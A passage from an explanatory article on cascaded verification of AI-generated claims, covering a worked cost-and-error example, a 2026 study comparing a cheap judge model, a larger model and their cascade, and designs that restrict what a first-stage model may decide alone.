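3. A person checks the 2,500 unsettled claims and makes no mistakes.

The search catches 2,520 of the 10,000 errors and the person catches another 700, for a total of 3,220. Of the 6,780 errors that the cascade misses, 6,500 never reach the search, including all 5,000 self-consistent errors. A better search engine or more careful raters wouldn't catch these 6,500, because the cascade doesn't pass them on to either check.

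Suppose a search costs 2 cents per claim and a human judgement costs $2.50, the price that Niwa and colleagues paid. The cascade's last two stages then cost $6,500, on top of the cost of the samples. Sending all 100,000 claims to the search, and the fifth it leaves unsettled to people, would cost $52,000 and catch 9,200 errors. It would also wrongly reject 7,200 sound claims, compared with 720 for the cascade. The cascade looks very efficient by cost per error found, but it misses two thirds of the errors.

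Lowering the first threshold would send more of the inconsistent errors to the search but few of the self-consistent ones, which the first stage would flag last. A more useful precaution is to run the search on a random sample of the claims that the first stage accepts. In this example, about 74 of every 1,000 accepted claims are wrong, so even a small sample would reveal the problem.

### A cascade tested on labelled claims

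*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a two-stage cascade on 495 human-labelled claims, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. The first stage was Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. If Jev was not confident enough, GPT-6 Astra judged the claim instead. The table gives balanced accuracy, the measure used in the MiniCheck test.

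| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random 31% of claims sent to Astra | 73.4% | – | $2.81 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra alone. The test was too small to show which was more accurate overall, but the cascade accepted about 38 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra alone accepted 28. The cascade never sent Astra the claims that Jev got wrong with high confidence, including ten for which Jev reported complete certainty.

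Sending claims to Astra at random gave nearly the same balanced accuracy for slightly less money. The saving therefore came from using Astra less, and the test did not establish that selecting claims by Jev's confidence worked any better than selecting them at random. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUC of 0.87, but its confidence separated its own correct verdicts from its mistakes with an AUC of only 0.72. A cascade depends on the second AUC, which developers seldom report.

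The threshold was also unstable. Do Rosario and Atef chose it 1,000 times on different parts of the data, and the most common choice sent 17% of claims to Astra while the next most common sent 65%. When they chose and tested the threshold on the same claims, the cascade appeared to reach 75.8% at a cost of $1.62, so a developer who tunes a cascade this way will expect it to be cheaper and more accurate than it is. At the strictest threshold, the cascade accepted 27 unsupported claims, about as many as Astra, but it cost $6.43, which removed most of the saving.

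Both researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells claim verification, and they have released their data and code. Their results are also less favourable to cascades than such a company might want.

### Limiting what the first stage can decide

Some designs limit the decisions that a small first-stage model can make alone. In the cascade in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small inference model accepts a claim only if it finds support with confidence above 0.99. All other claims go to a larger judge model. The small model therefore can't reject a true claim by itself, but it can still accept a false one, and no later stage would correct that mistake.

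*CoVeR* (2026) restricts the first stage further, in systems that search repeatedly until a verifier decides they have enough evidence. The first stage can skip a call to the verifier when the call would clearly be futile, but it can't end the search. A mistaken skip may prolong the search, but it doesn't lead the system to accept a claim the verifier hasn't checked. The method still can't correct errors that the first stage and the verifier share, and these can be frequent. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent.

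The cascade proposed in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) never counts an unknown claim as supported. It can search for more evidence, ask the user to clarify, decline to answer or pass the claim to an expert, depending partly on how harmful and how reversible an error would be. A developer could apply the same principle to the first stage and search for evidence on every claim about a drug dose, however consistently the model repeats it. The search would then cover some of the confident errors that are missed when only uncertain claims are checked.
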